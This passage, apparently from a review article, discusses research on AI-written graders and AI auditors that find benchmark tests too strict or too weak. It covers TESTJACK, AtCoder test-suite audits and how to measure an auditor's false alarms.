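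In the other eight cases, the agent never got the grader to accept any correct solution. Each agent could run code in the task's environment only 20 times, and some used all 20 runs before they finished testing. The agents submitted the graders anyway, admitting in their final messages that they had not confirmed that a correct solution would pass. When GPT-6-astra was set to reason longer, it used up its runs much more often, and its overall score barely changed.

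The researchers chose the 16 graders because the graders had failed, so these cases show how such mistakes happen but not how common each kind is. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found in *Veritas* that AI-written graders err mainly by rejecting correct solutions, though the two papers share several authors. The *Veritas* team improved the graders with written advice, such as to check the type of an error message rather than its exact words. With this advice and two other aids, agreement between Claude Code's graders and the official ones on one benchmark rose from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.59.

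### Tests that accept bad work

Tests written by people can also be too weak. Yin and colleagues planned to include 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but dropped all of them, 35 because the official grader counted skipped tests as passes.

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor to find such cases. It reads a program that has passed the official tests, looks for requirements in the task description that the program may have missed, and writes new tests for them. It keeps a new test only if the original programmer's solution passes it. An AI reviewer then discards tests that check for anything the description doesn't ask for. Of 4,487 passing programs from five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. The figure was 7.6% for Verified and 29.2% for Pro.

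Many of these failures seem clear. One task was to make a music program store the locations of album pictures in its database, which meant adding a column. The AI's code never added the column, so the program couldn't store the locations. The code passed because the official test checked only that the program could find a picture file.

But tests written to catch weak programs can also be overspecified. One task asked for an indicator of whether a window that scrolls to follow new text is "following the end". The description didn't say what the indicator should show when automatic scrolling is off. The new test required "false" because the original solution shows that, but all 30 AI programs showed "true", which is just as sensible.

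Yao and colleagues blame the description rather than the programs if it doesn't state a requirement and more than half of the models ignore that requirement. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, the largest source of programs in the study, had unclear descriptions. The rule uses AI models to decide what a reader could infer, so it would fail if most models correctly guessed something that a person couldn't have known. It would also lead them to excuse a program for missing an obvious requirement that most models neglect.

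The full audit is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that reuses each new test on every program for the same task. It found 72% of the failures that the full audit had found, but the full audit supported only 49% of its rejections. Both figures measure agreement with the full audit, not with human judgment. GPT-5.5 ran the full audit, so the agents that wrote and reviewed the tests may have shared misreadings.

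### Where AI auditors have done best

The strongest evidence for AI auditors comes from programming contests, where the problem statement determines one correct output for each input. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the statements of 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder, with one human solution to each. The agents wrote difficult inputs without seeing the official tests or the programs under audit. The researchers then ran these inputs on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted.

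A program failed a test only if its output differed from the one that eight accepted human solutions agreed on. A separate program checked that the problem statement allowed the test's input. One agent's tests produced 729 repeatable failures. The researchers withdrew 125 because a larger group of human solutions contradicted the original eight, and another 15 because of rounding differences, which left 589 faulty programs. Five agents together found 906 faulty programs, or 4.4% of the programs. A person checked 203 of the findings and found none wrong.

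Almost all of the 125 withdrawn failures came from a single problem on which the eight human solutions had given unreliable answers, so people can share errors too. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues found 15 cases in which several AI programs gave the same wrong answer and outvoted three human solutions that gave the correct one. If the researchers had relied on the AI programs' vote, they would have marked correct programs as faulty.

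The official tests still caught 1,136 faulty programs that the same agent's tests missed. A contest site should therefore use AI-written tests in addition to its own, not in place of them.

This method is harder to apply to ordinary software or essays. Xie and colleagues left out problems with more than one valid answer, while most real tasks have many. An auditor can prove that a contest program is wrong by showing one input and its correct output, but has no comparably simple way to prove that an essay deserved to pass.

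### Fixing one error without causing the other

Loosening a test may let bad work through, and adding one may reject good work, so an auditor who looks for only one kind of fault will tend to make the grader too lenient or too strict. TestJack, for instance, assumes that the official tests never require more than the description does, but Aggarwal and Hu's models found that they do in about a quarter of the tasks in Verified and a third of those in Pro.

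An organisation can guard against this by keeping two sets of examples for each task and running the grader on both after every change to it. One set should contain good solutions that differ as much as possible, and the other bad solutions, including nearly correct ones. In the pylint task, the good set would include a fix that uses ~/.local/share, and the bad set one that uses /tmp/pylint. The original test fails the good fix and the loosened test passes the bad one, so both tests need more work.

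### What would settle the question

Researchers can best judge an AI auditor against faults that other people found independently. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and judged that 25.7% had major problems. The maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had separately listed 21 faults to repair, and the auditor found 14 of them. It also reported other problems, and the researchers confirmed eight of the 11 they checked by hand.

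That test is fair but small. AI may also have contributed to the maintainers' list, since *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes AI agents helping to find faults in the same benchmark and propose repairs for the maintainers to review. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in an account of that work that 28 of the 89 tasks had faults. Repairing them raised AI agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the agents' ranking.

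An auditor should also have to identify the right fault. If any complaint about a faulty task counted as a success, an auditor that complained about every task would get full marks. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested AI auditors on faults that benchmark makers had acknowledged. A system based on GPT-5.4 identified the cause of 35% to 60% of them. Counting any complaint about a faulty task overstated an auditor's success by as much as 54 percentage points.

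A study needs to report how many good tests the auditor flags as well as how many bad ones it misses. Suppose an auditor catches 89% of bad tests and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 tests where 250 are bad, it will flag about 253, and 88% of those flags will be right. If only 20 tests are bad, it will flag about 57, and only 31% of those flags will be right. An auditor that is very useful for a neglected grader could therefore raise mostly false alarms on a good one.

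Measuring shared blind spots requires different test cases. Aggarwal and Hu's known good tasks were ones that nearly all AI systems solve, so some of their tests may require an unstated detail that every model happens to get right. Researchers could give some of these tasks to human programmers who don't know the projects, and have other people judge whether the fixes work. If the tests rejected many working human fixes on tasks that AI auditors had approved, the auditors and the AI programmers would probably be making the same assumptions.
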